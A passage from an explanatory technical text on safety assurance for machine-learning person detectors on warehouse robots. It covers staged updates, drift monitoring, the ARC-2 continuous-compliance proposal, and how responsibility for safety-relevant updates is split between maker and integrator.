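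The operator can then install the new version on a few robots. Ten robots working 20 hours a day for a week accumulate 1,400 hours of operation. If none of them fails, the 3/n rule excludes only failure rates above about one in 470 hours. A staged release can catch serious mistakes before they reach the whole fleet, but it cannot show that the new version meets PL d. The robots in the first stage still need a certified scanner, a lower speed or some other protection that does not depend on the new software.

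If the new version performs badly, the operator may want to roll back to the old one. The evidence for the old version applies again only if everything around the detector is also the same as before. For example, the old detector may never have been tested with the new driver. Three detector versions, two drivers and two policies make 12 combinations, and the builder should prevent the robot from starting with any that lack approval. Developers also need to decide when an update is safe to install and how the robot detects a failed one. TR 5469 raises both as design questions. A simple rule for the warehouse robot would be to update it only while it is parked with the motor power off.

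Mixed fleets also slow the collection of evidence. If a thousand robots are evenly split among four versions, each version needs 600 days instead of 150 to accumulate three million hours.

### Drift without an update

The evidence can become outdated even if nobody changes the software. Data drift means the inputs come to differ from the training data, for example because the season changes or a replacement sensor has slightly different electrical characteristics. Concept drift means the right answer for a given input has changed. If the operator raises the robot's speed limit from 1.0 to 1.5 metres per second, the robot may now need to stop immediately for a person three metres away, which it did not need to do before.

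Accidents and missed people are too rare to reveal drift in a good detector quickly. At the network's limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ misses per hour, 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day would miss one person every 100 days on average. If drift doubled the rate, they would miss one every 50 days, and the operator would need many months to notice the difference. A rise in the number of frames the network needs to find someone, or in the share of images that look unfamiliar, gives earlier warning. Such a warning should lead to an investigation and perhaps offline retraining. The robot should not correct itself as it works, since TR 5469 allows learning in operation only where the AI cannot affect the safety function.

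### Can compliance be measured continuously?

*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes that a robot should have to demonstrate compliance throughout its working life. It extends the earlier scheme in *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), which was designed to authorise one particular robot for one type of task at one site. Eide and Holt work at Wybe Labs, which developed the scheme's capability tests and authorisation levels.

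ARC-2 treats compliance as a distance:

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

B is the certified region, the range of states the certification covered, and S(t) is the robot's state at time t. The distance from S(t) to B is zero when the robot is inside the region. Outside it, the robot remains compliant as long as the distance stays within an agreed tolerance. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody can measure this distance directly, so the robot would monitor substitutes in four areas: the model, its cognitive abilities, its performance at work and its environment.

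The scheme's response depends on what has changed. If the robot's behaviour deteriorates, it automatically loses some of its permissions and regains them only after a supervised trial and an audit. Any confirmed failure becomes a compulsory test in the next certification. The scheme also separates withdrawing permission from stopping the robot, because a robot that freezes while lifting a patient may cause the harm that stopping was meant to prevent. These rules are sensible, and a builder could adopt several of them without the rest of the scheme.

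ARC-2's rule for gradual changes in the environment is harder to defend. It calls for recertification or a revised description of the permitted environment, and explicitly rules out reduced permissions on the grounds that the robot itself has not deteriorated. But if new lighting has made the camera's old test results unreliable, the robot should slow down or rely on its scanner until someone completes the review.

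The proposal is also untested. Eide and Holt give no validated thresholds, detection rates or simulation results, and they leave open whether the mechanism that withdraws permission needs its own SIL or PL. For a stop function, the proposal's basic weakness is that every substitute measure can look normal while the detector misses a person. The earlier paper's example requirement for a robot in an institution such as a hospital includes 400 supervised hours. By the 3/n rule, 400 hours without a dangerous failure would support a limit of one dangerous failure in 133 hours, which is 7,500 times the PL d limit. ARC-2 could help an operator decide when to investigate, but it cannot replace the evidence for the safety function.

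In related work on dynamic safety cases, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed in 2015 that engineers connect the claims in a safety argument to data from operation and revise the argument when the data contradict it. In the warehouse robot's assurance case, the claim that people cross its path no more than ten times an hour could be linked to the scanner's log. If the log showed 20 crossings an hour, the builder would know which calculations to redo. Assumptions that the robot can measure are easy to check this way, but the claim that the detector misses at most one person in 20 million is much harder to check, because the robot can't log the people it fails to detect.

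### Who is responsible when the maker updates the robot?

Often one company makes the robot and another, the integrator, installs it and validates it on site. The impact analysis needs both companies, because the maker knows what changed in the software and the integrator knows the site's aisles, protective zones and people.

If the new GPU driver adds 50 milliseconds to the detector's longest response time, the required separation grows by about 16 centimetres when the robot is driving at 1.5 metres per second and a person is approaching at 1.6. The maker can measure the delay in a laboratory, but only someone who knows the site can tell whether the protective zone has 16 centimetres to spare.

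The 61508 Association expects a modification plan to cover every site where the software runs. When several parties share the validation, the software developer must give its results to the integrator responsible for the whole system. This divides the work reasonably well, but it assumes the integrator is still involved. After two years, the integrator's contract may have ended, while the maker can still update the robot remotely.

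The EU's new Machinery Regulation gives the manufacturer's duties to anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine. The term includes digital changes that the original manufacturer did not plan and that create a new hazard or increase a risk so much that the machine needs new protective measures. A customer who installs a home-made detector could easily fall under this rule. How the rule applies is less clear when a robot's maker sends out a planned update but the integrator declared the conformity of the complete installation. ARC-2 does not settle this, since it leaves open how duties under the EU's AI Act would be split between a system's provider and the company that uses it.

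The parties should therefore settle the question by contract before the first update. The maker should be responsible for the software and the impact analysis, and should state every quantity that affects the site, such as response time, detection range and stopping distance. A named person at the integrator or the operator should check these quantities against the site's safety calculations and approve the installation. The robot should not accept an update to its safety function without that approval. If an urgent security fix cannot wait for the site check, the operator can run the robots at a lower speed until the check is complete.
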